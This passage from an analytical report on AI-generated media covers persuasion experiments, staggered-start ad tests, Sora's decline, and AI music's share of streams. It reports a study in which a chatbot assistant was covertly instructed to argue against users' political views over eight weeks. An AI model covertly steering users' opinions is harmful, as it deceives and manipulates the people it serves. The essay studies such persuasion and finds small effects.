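In an experiment that pays everyone to read, A has a 50% larger effect than B, but in a feed B's effect is two-thirds larger than A's. A would need a third of the feed's audience to read it to match B. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the feed result is typical, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than ordinary content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

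Chen and colleagues measured both how much a chatbot persuades people who have to pay attention and how many people choose to talk to it. When participants had to pay attention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed opinions on immigration about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher, and it made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers then ran ads on Meta offering people $1 to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If each conversation raised support by about five percentage points, the lasting effect measured in the experiment, the average shift among everyone who saw the ads would be 0.04 points.

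The chatbot would cost an estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video ads. This result depends on the assumption that the chatbot keeps its full experimental effect in the real world while the video keeps only 1%, the lowest guess among 12 experts. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

In the best field test so far, people used a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general assistant on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then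 had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people in the eight-week group never came across the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered one of its arguments by 51 percentage points. With the 0.36 shift from the paid conversation, the formula above would predict an average shift of 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18, five times what Velez and colleagues found. People who encountered the arguments shifted by only about 0.07. They had seen a passing remark instead of a full discussion, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose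 habits gave the chatbot more openings encountered over twice as many arguments but changed their minds no more than other users.

The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week with the chatbot, so participants could avoid the subject but not the chatbot. The experiment had no human persuader for comparison. It shows that an effect measured on people paid to engage can shrink drastically in ordinary use, but not whether AI's lead over humans would shrink by the same proportion.

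Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Small average effects would be hard to see in an election result, so the lack of visible cases is weaker evidence than the field test.

### What persuasion results imply about attention

Persuasion experiments provide some evidence about holding attention, because participants in the contest with experts could leave after two exchanges. On average, they stayed for 6.4 exchanges with the slowed-down AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters, but the two were equally persuasive. At full speed, the AI was much more persuasive, although people stayed about as long (6.5 exchanges). Keeping people in a conversation is different from changing their minds, though AI did well at both among people who were paid to start.

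Persuading people can also conflict with holding their attention, because arguments that persuade people who have to read them may drive away readers who are free to leave. Velez and colleagues had the openly persuasive and stealthy versions of their chatbot answer the same messages, then scored the replies with software that predicts which ones users will like. The openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower. Even the stealthy version made people slightly less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend.

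A finding that AI messages persuade better than human ones is evidence about people who have already started reading or chatting, and it can't show that more people would start. To test both steps together, researchers would need to put the AI and human messages in a feed, let people scroll past them, and then ask everyone for their opinion, including those who skipped the message. This would measure the change in opinion per showing, much as a test of watch time measures seconds per showing.

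Such a test is expensive because it needs many participants. Suppose that, after allowing for people's first ratings, opinions have a standard deviation of 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4-point gap between messages A and B in a feed, researchers would need about 14,000 people per message. If they paid everyone to read the messages, A would lead by a full point, and about 2,300 people per message would be enough. But this cheaper test would favour A, even though B does better in the feed.

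## Checking whether the effect lasts

Most tests of AI media end within weeks, and many show each person a single item. But an advertiser that switches to AI pictures, or a platform that fills its feed with AI clips, is affected by how people respond over a much longer period. An advantage measured in the first two weeks may later shrink, grow or reverse.

### Novelty, wear-out and learning

A novelty effect is a response to something's newness that fades with familiarity. Someone who gets a video in which a presenter says their name may click out of curiosity the first time but not the fifth.

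Wear-out is the loss of effect that comes with repetition. The tenth showing of an ad, or the tenth ad in the same style, usually gets less attention than the first, and this is true of human-made work too.

Learning is a change in what people know or expect. It can lower attention to AI media, as when people start to recognise AI pictures and skip them, or raise it, as when they get used to AI voices that bothered them at first.

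The remedy depends on the cause. A fresh picture in a different style would undo wear-out but do little for an audience that had learned to skip AI pictures. If the lead came only from novelty, it was never going to last, and the advertiser has nothing to fix. Researchers can't tell these causes apart by showing each person an ad only once. Kapoor and Kumar, who tested their WhatsApp videos that way, told Zaino that the effect may wear off as such ads become common.

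A two-week test is not much better, because its average can hide a shrinking lead. Suppose an AI ad and a human-made ad start on the same day, and the AI ad gets 20% more clicks on day 1 but only 4% more on day 14. If the lead shrinks by the same fraction each day, it averages 10% over the two weeks, and the company will probably report that average.

Two weeks of data also don't show whether the lead will last. If it keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, it will be about 0.7% by day 28. But it could instead be levelling off at 3%, which would also fit a lead of 20% on day 1 and 4% on day 14. During the test, the two curves differ most around the middle, with day 7 leads of 9.5% and 7.6%. With 100,000 impressions per ad per day and a CTR near 1%, the margin of error on one day's lead is about nine percentage points, too large to tell the curves apart. Reducing it to two points would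 take nearly two million impressions per ad per day.

Everyone in the test started on 1 March, so everyone's fourteenth day was 14 March. More data from this test wouldn't show whether the lead fell because people tired of the ad or because of the date, for instance if a rival began a sale that week.

### Starting groups on different dates

The standard remedy is to first show the ad to different people on different dates, so that on any given day some are new to it and others have been seeing it for weeks.

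1. Before the test, randomly divide the users into groups A, B and C. Within each group, randomly give half the people the AI ad and half the human-made ad.
2. Start group A on 1 March, group B on 8 March and group C on 14 March. Until its start date, a group sees neither ad.
3. On 14 March, compute the AI ad's lead within each group.
4. Compare the groups. They share the same weather, news and rival offers, so a difference between them comes from how long they have been seeing the ads.
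5. Plot each group's lead by days since first exposure instead of by date. If the curves lie on top of one another, exposure explains the decline. If they all dip on the same date, something happened on that date.

Here are invented results for 14 March.

| Group | Days since first exposure | CTR of AI ad | CTR of human ad | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.78% | 0.75% | 4% |
| B | 7 | 0.93% | 0.85% | 9% |
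| C | 1 | 1.20% | 1.00% | 20% |

Group C's lead on 14 March equals group A's lead on 1 March, so the whole 16-point drop came from exposure, not the date. If group C's lead had been 4%, the date would account for the whole drop. At 12%, the date and exposure would each account for eight points.

The human ad also lost a quarter of its click rate in two weeks, so both ads need the same start date. A company that compares a new AI ad with a human campaign already months old gives the AI ad an advantage because it is newer.

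Staggered dates separate the effect of exposure from that of the calendar, but they don't distinguish fading novelty from wear-out or learning. To do that, the company could randomly show each person in group A one of three new ads on 15 March: an AI ad in the same style, an AI ad in a different style, or a human-made ad. If clicks recover only when the style changes, the old style had worn out. If both AI ads get few clicks and the human-made ad gets many, people have probably learned to skip AI ads or lost their curiosity about them. Asking people which ads they think AI made would help distinguish these two explanations, because they have to recognise AI ads to learn to skip them.

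Even a careful version of this design has two problems. People who stay until day 14 may like the ads more than people who left, so the analyst should count everyone assigned to a group, including those who left. Group C also isn't really new to AI on 14 March, because its members have seen AI pictures elsewhere for years. The design measures the effect of exposure to one campaign, and would miss a slow change in how the whole public responds to AI work, because that change affects newcomers and veterans alike.

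### Lessons from long-running experiments

Companies that run thousands of online tests have met these problems with every kind of new feature. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) gives the example of notifications, which people respond to eagerly until they learn to ignore or disable them. It measures the novelty effect by comparing people seeing a feature for the first time with people who have seen it many times, much like comparing groups C and A. It also describes a less demanding automatic check that looks for effects that fade over time, but that check can't distinguish novelty from other trends with the same shape, such as an effect that is larger on the weekend a test starts and smaller by Monday.

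Effects can also start low and grow when people are attached to the old version and need time to adjust, which is called primacy. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) covers this case and applies a method called difference-in-differences to many Microsoft experiments. The method compares how two groups change over the same period and treats the difference between those changes as the effect. It is easier to run than a specially designed experiment and needs less data, but it can go wrong when an effect varies with time for some other reason. For example, if an AI picture of a beach does well only in sunny weeks, an effect of the weather may look like a change in the users.

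The best-known evidence that people learn to ignore things online comes from Google. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) warn that the effect measured during an experiment doesn't always predict the effect after launch, once users have changed their behaviour. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied changes in how inclined people are to interact with the ads on Google's results page. They call a decrease "ads blindness" and an increase "sightedness".

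Greg Linden explains the mechanism in the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022). When Google shows more ads, revenue rises at first, but the extra ads are worse than the ones it was already showing. Over time, people look at and click on ads less, and they come back less often. Google cut advertising on mobile devices by 50% as a result of this work.

An early gain can turn into a loss. In a hypothetical case, a site goes from two ads per page to three, and clicks rise 30% in the first week. Someone relying on a two-week test would keep the third ad. Over the following months, though, users become 25% less likely to click on any ad, leaving total clicks at 1.30 × 0.75, or 97.5%, of their original level.

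AI media could cause the same kind of learning, since it lets a platform add many cheap items whose average quality may be lower. Viewers would then give less attention to everything in the feed, including human work, because recent clips had wasted their time. Comparing AI and human clips shown to the same viewers would not reveal this, because both kinds lose attention together. Detecting it requires giving different people different amounts of AI work for months. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) did this with ads in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, following how members' behaviour changed under different ad densities.

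Such tests can run for years. Collis' *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* draws on a nine-year experiment on Facebook. Facebook also keeps a holdout group of users who don't get the changes it tests on everyone else, so that it can measure the combined effect of those changes. A platform could hold some users out of AI clips in the same way. It would have to start soon, because years of exposure to AI clips can't be undone.

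### Sora and Vibes

In late September 2025, Meta and OpenAI opened feeds that showed only AI video. These were the closest thing to a large test of AI-only viewing, but they weren't experiments, because people chose to join and both companies changed their products along the way.

OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September with Sora 2, its newest video model at the time. The app was invitation-only and limited to iPhones, but it reached a million downloads in five days, faster than ChatGPT had. The later figures come from the analytics firm Appfigures, and the two accounts of them in the table differ for December.

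| Downloads, in millions | Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* | Broderick and Bumas, in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since* |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to end of October 2025 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| November | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| December | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | not covered |

The November total hides a decline on iPhones because it includes the Android version, which came out early that month. Broderick and Bumas put iPhone downloads at 2.7 million by the end of October, 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December. But downloads measure how many people get an app, so they will fall once it has reached its keenest fans, even if every one of them uses it daily.

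Daily users would be a better measure, but the estimates are inconsistent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s finding that Sora grew to about a million users, quickly fell to around 500,000 and never recovered. The Ankler's *How Hollywood Choked Sora 2's Rise* gives a similar peak but a smaller fall, to about 750,000 a day. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts the peak shortly after the launch. That is hard to reconcile with an outside estimate in Briefly's *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed*, which has Sora averaging 110,000 daily users in October and 673,000 in November. There is good evidence that daily use fell, but it's unclear when.

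In March 2026 Sora still averaged 4.7 million monthly users, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026). If about 500,000 of them opened it on a typical day, the average monthly user opened it roughly three days a month. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources that may count users differently, but it suggests people treated Sora more as an occasional toy than a daily feed.

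OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April. The company also dropped video generation from ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a possible return. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a start-up whose founders include Bill Peebles, the former head of the Sora project, would adapt the model for film-makers. The two sides hadn't settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights. The deal would bring back a tool for professionals but not the feed.

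Meta's Vibes, which opened as a feed inside the Meta AI app, followed a different course. On its earnings call in late October 2025, Meta said that retention was "looking good so far" and that use was growing quickly every week (TipRanks, *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*). According to internal documents described by Briefly, Vibes had about 2 million daily users on 9 November and was growing by about 1% a week. That pace amounts to 68% a year, which is respectable but not quick for a feed less than two months old.

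Meta began testing Vibes as a standalone app in February 2026, in countries including Mexico and Brazil, according to Kata's *Meta Vibes* (2026). Meta's stated reason was the feed's "strong early traction," quoted in Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed*. A Meta help page describes a Vibes app and website where people can edit clips of up to 10 seconds.

Meta was expanding Vibes less than two months before OpenAI gave up on Sora, but that doesn't mean Vibes clips hold people's attention longer. Meta could show Vibes to people who had opened the Meta AI app for another reason, such as setting up their smart glasses, while OpenAI had to persuade people to open an app that did only one thing. None of these figures shows how long people watched, or whether the same people came in September and November.

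### Why Sora's audience shrank

Broderick and Bumas attribute the interest in Sora to novelty. They say AI products typically draw a wave of curiosity, then use falls steeply as ordinary people get bored, leaving obsessive users and trolls. Their best evidence is from accounts that reposted Sora clips to Instagram and YouTube, which had their biggest successes in the first week or two after the launch. In the first half of December, only 20 YouTube videos with a Sora hashtag reached a million views. This count is less conclusive because creators may have stopped using the hashtag once it no longer drew viewers.

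Copyright limits are a strong rival explanation, since they arrived at almost the same time. In the first days, people made clips of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform and of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, grilling Pikachus. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to generate anything without an error message. The Ankler argues that the app's growth was stifled by Hollywood's defence of its characters and stars, along with tighter limits on what and how much people could generate. On this account, people hadn't tired of AI video but could no longer get the kind they had come for.

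OpenAI could test whether people left because the novelty faded or because of the new limits by comparing users who joined at different times. People who joined in November never had the unrestricted version. If they left as fast as those who joined on the first day, fading novelty would be the more likely cause. If many early users left during the week of the new limits and later users stayed, the limits would be the more likely cause.

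Cost explains Sora's closure better than it explains the lost users. At a million dollars a day and 500,000 daily users, Sora cost about $2 per user per day. The Ankler reports that people spent roughly $367,000 in the app in January 2026, or around 1% of a month's costs, although ChatGPT subscribers who used Sora also brought in money. In a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*, Altman said that OpenAI had to concentrate its computing power on "automated researchers and companies". OpenAI might have closed even a popular feed at that price, and might have kept a cheaper one with half a million daily users.

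Sora may also have lost users because most of their friends were on other apps. OpenAI hoped to start a social network, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) notes that people could put themselves into the clips. But users could also post their clips to other apps, so someone could watch a friend's Sora video on Instagram without opening Sora. If this mattered, users with several friends on Sora should have stayed longest, and the app's decline would understate the attention its clips received.

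Demand for making AI video doesn't seem to have collapsed. Kling AI, a video generator owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou, averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg, and its weekly users rose 4% in the week after OpenAI announced the closure. But Kling is mainly a tool, and people who enjoy making AI clips may have little interest in watching strangers' clips.

Fading novelty and the copyright limits probably both reduced Sora's audience, and the public figures can't separate their effects. The figures are still evidence against the idea that a feed of AI clips, at the quality of late 2025, could hold a mass audience on its own for long. A comparable new app with only human clips would have been a better comparison than TikTok, since most new apps lose many of their first users whoever makes the content.

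### Sameness

Wear-out depends on how alike the items are. AI work seems to share traits, such as tidy plots and over-explained themes in AI stories and the overuse of "notably" in AI-edited text.

Suppose a person's response to a style falls by 1% each time they see it, and their feed shows them 60 ads a month. If the ads come in 20 styles, the person sees each style about three times, and their response to it falls by about 3% over the month. If all 60 advertisers use the same AI tool and the tool has one house style, the person's response falls by about 45%.

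In the second feed, each advertiser's use of the AI style makes it draw less attention for all the others. An advertiser who tests it early, when few others use it, will measure a lead that disappears once everyone uses the style. Staggered start dates within one campaign wouldn't reveal this, because people in every group see the other advertisers' pictures.

Showing each person only one story or picture can't reveal whether viewers tire of AI media, though it is often the best way to compare two items. To measure fatigue, researchers could show each person 30 clips in a row and record how long they watch the first few and the last few. Some people would see clips from one AI model, some from several models, some from 30 different human makers and some from a single human maker. The last group is needed because one person's work is repetitive too. If viewers tire of a single AI model no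 faster than of a single human maker, the problem is a lack of variety in makers rather than AI itself. A platform could then fix it by mixing models or asking for more varied styles.

The closest existing evidence is from the ten-question quiz, where Claude's lead over paid human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. Distrust after Claude's false arguments may explain this better than boredom. It is still unclear whether, or how quickly, audiences tire of sameness in AI stories, pictures or video.

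### Repeating a test with new models and new audiences

AI models improve and audiences gain experience over the years, so repeating a test later measures the combined effect of both. In Chu and Liu's 2024 experiments, ChatGPT's stories absorbed readers at most as well as human ones did. In Sears and Weisberg's 2026 experiment, ChatGPT's stories absorbed readers more, but the stories, the readers and the human competition had all changed. Similarly, the AI landscape ads' lead shrank over 18 months, but the company had also replaced the human ads.

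Researchers can separate the changes by keeping the original items and showing them again. For example, a team might run a test in 2024 and repeat it in 2026, using the same archived human-made clips for comparison both times.

| Year of test | AI clips | AI lead in watch time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Made by a 2024 model | +5% |
| 2026 | The same clips from 2024 | −4% |
| 2026 | Made by a 2026 model | +5% |

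The middle row shows that the audience has become nine points less receptive to the old clips, and that the newer model has made up the loss. A team that compared only the first and last rows would conclude that nothing had changed. The lead will disappear if audiences keep learning and models stop improving, and it will grow if models keep improving after audiences have learned all they can.

The test needs archived human clips as well as archived AI clips, since fashions change and an old clip may hold attention less well simply because it looks old. Comparing old AI clips with old human clips removes that problem if both kinds date at the same speed, which is doubtful for AI clips whose glitches tie them to a particular year.

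The team has to save the generated clips, because the model may not be available later. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would close outside developers' access to Sora in September 2026, five months after closing the app. Researchers probably won't be able to make new Sora 2 clips for a comparison in 2027.

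## Measuring the share of total attention that goes to AI work

The market claim is about attention share, the fraction of all viewing, listening or reading time that goes to AI work. Winning head-to-head tests doesn't establish this claim, because outside a test people have to come across an item first, and it competes with everything else ever published.

Because listening time is limited, more uploads can mean fewer plays per track. *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (Ingham, 2026) uses Deezer's figures to calculate that the service received about 170,000 tracks a day in April 2026, some 70% more than fifteen months earlier. AI music made up almost all of the increase, since human uploads rose only from about 90,000 to 95,000 a day. If total listening to new releases stayed the same, the average new track, human or AI, lost about 41% of its plays.

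With so much music available, the recommender largely decides what people hear. On an earnings call, Spotify co-chief executive Gustav Söderström welcomed the growth in AI music because it makes "the recommendation problem even more important".

### Uploads and streams on Deezer

The table puts Deezer's much-quoted April 2026 figures for uploads and streams (plays) beside those from its other announcements.

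| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | AI share of uploads | AI share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | not given |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | up to 3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Deezer estimated in November 2025 that AI-generated music made up about 0.5% of streams, so the share has probably grown. The range is too wide to tell whether it is still growing.

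If *u* is AI's share of uploads and *a* its share of streams, an AI track's plays relative to a human track's are

(*a* / *u*) / ((1 − *a*) / (1 − *u*)).

With *a* at 3% and *u* at 44%, the result is 0.068 / 1.73, or 0.039, so an AI track seems to get about one twenty-fifth as many plays as a human one. With *a* at 1%, it seems to get about one seventy-eighth as many.

### Plays by bots

Some of those plays had no listener. Streaming services typically divide a royalty pool in proportion to plays, so a fraudster can upload tracks, have bots play them, and take money that would have gone to other musicians. AI makes the tracks cheap to produce. Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, estimate that generating and distributing 6,000 tracks costs $126 a year, or about two cents per track.

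According to Deezer (2026), up to 85% of streams on AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025, "depending on the month", compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. The 85% is therefore a peak, though the April announcement gives its headline figures without that qualification. If AI tracks got 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks would be 0.45% of all streams, or about 0.5% of genuine streams. If 70% were fraudulent, a figure also given in the April announcement, they would be about 1% of genuine streams.

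Fraud also makes the upload figure harder to interpret. Deezer believes that fraud is the main purpose of uploading AI tracks, and fraudsters don't care whether anyone likes the music. An unknown part of the 44% was therefore never meant to attract listeners, so its lack of listeners is weak evidence of what audiences want.

### Tracks of the same age

A larger problem with the one twenty-fifth figure is that it divides plays of all the music on the service by uploads from a single period. Ingham cites the data firm Luminate's count of 253 million tracks on streaming services at the end of 2025, and a day's uploads add less than 0.1% to that. Every play of a 1970s hit counts toward the human total, although nobody could have uploaded an AI song in the 1970s.

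Counting only plays of tracks from the same period as the uploads fixes this. If those tracks get a share *n* of all streams, (1 − *a*) in the formula becomes (*n* − *a*). Deezer doesn't publish *n*, so the table shows results for several values. The last column excludes bot plays, assuming that 85% of AI streams are fraudulent and that the other fraudulent streams are spread evenly over human music.

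| Share of streams going to tracks from the period | AI track's plays as a share of a human track's | The same, without bots |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 22% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 55% | 8.7% |

The same published figures are consistent with AI tracks performing about half as well as new human tracks, or less than a hundredth as well. A good comparison would use AI and human tracks released in the same week, count genuine plays over the same number of days, and match unknown AI acts with unknown human ones, since stars already have millions of fans.

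Adjusting for the age of competing tracks matters only for conclusions about how well a typical AI track does. It doesn't affect the market claim, because if AI tracks get 3% of plays, that is their share however old the competing tracks are.

### AI music on Spotify

Wu and Passananti's team at the University of Chicago came closer to comparing tracks of the same age. Spotify doesn't label AI music, so they matched 40.7 million Spotify tracks released since January 2024 to the same tracks on Deezer and used Deezer's labels. The AI music generators Suno and Udio both date from around the start of that period, but the data doesn't show which version of a generator made a track.

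Since release, 93% of the AI tracks had received fewer than 1,000 plays, compared with 64% of the human ones. Because AI tracks are newer on average, the researchers also counted plays for both kinds of track between January and May 2026.

| Plays in the five months | AI tracks | Human tracks | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 4.7% | 10.5% | 2 times |
| At least 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10 times |
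| At least 10 million | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 100 times |

Most tracks get few plays, so the 93% figure reflects less badly on AI music than it might seem. According to Luminate, 88% of all tracks got fewer than 1,000 plays in 2025, and 55.3 million got none. AI music falls furthest behind among the most popular tracks, where the gap widens from twofold to a hundredfold.

The study counted modest hits, meaning tracks with at least 6,000 plays a month. AI artists released about 8,500 of them in the latest month, while human artists averaged 72,000 a month in late 2025. AI tracks were about 46% of the releases the researchers could classify in early November 2025. These figures cover about the same period, and a rough comparison suggests that an AI release was one-seventh as likely as a human one to become a modest hit. That is much higher than one twenty-fifth, though some of the AI hits may have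 reached 6,000 plays because of bots.

Wu and colleagues estimate that AI tracks earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties in those five months, or $13.4 million. These tracks made up 5.1% of the catalogue and over 40% of weekly releases. The average AI track therefore earned about 1/18 as much as the average human track if the comparison uses AI's share of the catalogue, and about 1/220 as much if it uses AI's share of releases.

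AI acts also seem to build weaker followings. After a first top hit, the median daily plays of an act's tracks rose sixteenfold for human musicians but fivefold for AI acts. However, a track counted as a top hit if it was in the top 1% of its own category. An AI track needs far fewer plays to reach that threshold, and a smaller hit would bring a smaller boost to any act.

Exposure is also part of the explanation. Spotify has no plans to exclude AI tracks from recommendations, yet they were only 1.2% of the 33 million tracks in the recommendation network that the researchers mapped. Recommendations from 84% of human tracks never led to an AI track. In a simulation of 500,000 listeners who started with a popular human song and followed recommendations for about an hour, 4.4% of sessions included any AI music. But once an AI track had played, the next was also AI about 39% of the time.

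The researchers take the low share as a sign that listeners prefer human music. They may be right, but the share could also be low because recommenders have little data on new acts that nobody has played. The crawl started from Spotify's official playlists, so it may have missed clusters of AI music that few other tracks lead to.

The labels can miss AI songs that have been altered. The researchers uploaded 20 Suno songs that they had altered, for example by compressing the file or shifting the pitch, and Deezer's detector missed all 20. Deezer told them it had found little evidence that uploaders do this. The study also couldn't count the more than 75 million "spammy" tracks that Spotify says it has removed. Undetected AI music makes AI's share of listening look too small, while the missing spam probably makes the average AI track look more popular than it was.

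### AI video in a new account's feed

The best-known figures for video count what platforms show users. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos it was shown as AI slop or not. According to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, 294 of them (59%) were slop. A similar test of YouTube Shorts found that 104 of 500 (21%) were slop.

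Kapwing defined slop as videos with obvious AI visuals, or low-quality compilations with clearly AI-made scripts and voiceovers. This definition includes some videos with human-made visuals and excludes AI clips that pass as real. Reviewers sorted the videos by hand. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* (2026) describes the 21% on YouTube as AI-created videos and gives a separate figure of 33% for "brain rot", which need not be AI-made. The two platforms' figures may therefore not measure quite the same thing.

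The 59% comes from 500 videos shown to one account, so the margin of error of about four points for 500 independent draws doesn't apply. The recommender chose each video partly in response to what the account had done before, and an account opened in another country, or one that lingered on a different first clip, might have had a very different feed. Showing 10 videos to each of 50 accounts would give a better estimate for new users in general. Either design would provide little information about established users, who probably account for most viewing and whose feeds reflect their own habits.

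Nor do the figures show how long anyone watched. The table applies the watch-time formula from the invented video app to Kapwing's two counts.

| Time per AI clip, relative to a human clip | AI share of watch time if 59% of clips are AI | If 21% are |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 74% | 34% |
| Equal | 59% | 21% |
| Half | 42% | 12% |
| One-tenth | 13% | 3% |

Kapwing's counts are compatible with any row, and neither TikTok nor YouTube publishes the number needed to choose among them.

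Large audiences have watched AI video, but the available figures lack totals for comparison. In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels with 35 million subscribers and nearly 5 billion lifetime views under its policy on inauthentic content. Some slop channels earn up to $4 million a year from advertising, according to Stat Significant. Calculating AI video's share of attention would require the platform's total views over the same period and watch times for both AI and human-made video.

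Kapwing also reviewed 10,742 TikTok videos in 20 categories and found that AI slop made up 57% of children's videos, about 35% of science and education videos, and less than 2% of fitness, music and fashion videos. It made up 97 of the 100 videos checked under the hashtag #CartoonKids. An average for "AI video" would hide these differences and change with the mix of categories people watch.

### The slop ceiling

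Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) argue in *Dream Machine*, a book about AI in the creative industries, that audiences are already limiting AI work, a limit they call the "slop ceiling". Their main evidence is Deezer's ratio of 44 to 3. They think that listeners with nearly unlimited choice mostly choose not to play synthetic music, and that adding more of it won't change this.

The argument holds even if people don't dislike AI songs. When there are far more competent songs than anyone can hear, competence is no longer a reason to choose one. People choose for other reasons, such as whether they care about the singer or whether a friend will be impressed that they found the song first. Cheap production adds songs without adding any of these reasons. Woodbridge and O'Hare suggest that audiences may also sense when nobody needed to express anything. They are least confident about their suggestion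 that audiences may expect an artist to have struggled for the right to their attention.

Spotify doesn't exclude AI music, yet AI tracks earn a fraction of a percent of its royalties. Their disadvantage is greatest among the biggest hits, and even successful AI acts seem to win fewer lasting fans. On Deezer, AI uploads grew ninefold between January 2025 and June 2026, while AI's share of streams stayed at or below 3%. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports a Luminate survey in which people moved from a positive to a negative view of AI music between May and November.

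The book's case studies are weaker evidence. Xania Monet, an R&B singer voiced by Suno, reached a Billboard radio chart in 2025 and got a record deal reported at $3 million, but had not become a star six months later. Breaking Rust, an AI country act, topped a chart of digital song sales with only about 3,000 downloads and then plateaued. The book doesn't compare these acts with newly signed human singers, most of whom don't become stars either. Telisha Jones, a poet, wrote Monet's lyrics, so the songs are arguably AI-assisted work, which Deezer's 3% figure mostly leaves out.

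The 3% probably doesn't measure how much AI music audiences will accept. Deezer excludes AI tracks from recommendations and playlists, which it says is "drastically limiting their organic reach". By August 2026 the policy had affected more than 42 million tracks. The low share may therefore reflect limited exposure, though Spotify's figures suggest that exclusion isn't the whole explanation. Deezer could test this by letting its recommender treat AI tracks like any others for a random 1% of users, then comparing how often those users skip, save and replay AI and human tracks.

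Platforms may also be limiting AI content themselves. Stat Significant proposes a "Maximum Allowable Slop", the level at which users lose interest and advertisers lose confidence, and expects platforms to stay below it to protect their income. An outsider would see the same low share whether listeners had rejected the music or the platform had removed it first. Platform policies can also raise the share. Spotify is building a licensed tool for AI remixes and covers, and its co-chief executive Alex Norström told investors that one song could become 100,000.

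Policy changes can alter the statistics without changing what anyone hears. In July 2026 Deezer said it would delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months. Deleting them will raise the average number of plays per AI track, which a later study could mistake for growing popularity.

### Hidden use

Some listening to AI music goes uncounted. In a survey Deezer published in November 2026, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But among more than 53,000 people who had moved to Deezer from other services in October, Deezer found that nearly 57% had at least one such track.

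The 57% figure is weak evidence about listening time. Suppose each newcomer brought 500 tracks, and each track had the same chance *p* of being AI-generated. The share of people with at least one AI track would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which equals 57% when *p* is about 0.17%. So most people could have some AI music even if only about one track in 600 were AI-generated. The figure is better evidence that people accept AI songs without knowing it, which counts against the idea that audiences can sense the difference.

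People don't always learn the truth later, either. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI problem is so bad random people are stepping in* describes an act called Slime Dot. GQ published an article about the act and eventually added a note conceding that the artist was an AI avatar. Because Spotify didn't label such acts, volunteers had built a database of them.

AI-assisted music is probably the largest gap. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said in an interview reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) that such tracks are harder to detect, and the company's new filter won't apply to them. If a tenth of the remaining 97% of streams went to songs made partly with AI, AI would be involved in almost 13% of listening instead of 3%. The more a musician reworks an AI draft, the more likely the result is to count as human, so some of AI's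 successes may be missed. Woodbridge and O'Hare could reply that this supports them, since a person helped make these songs. Their ceiling would then apply only to AI-generated work.

### Hits and total volume

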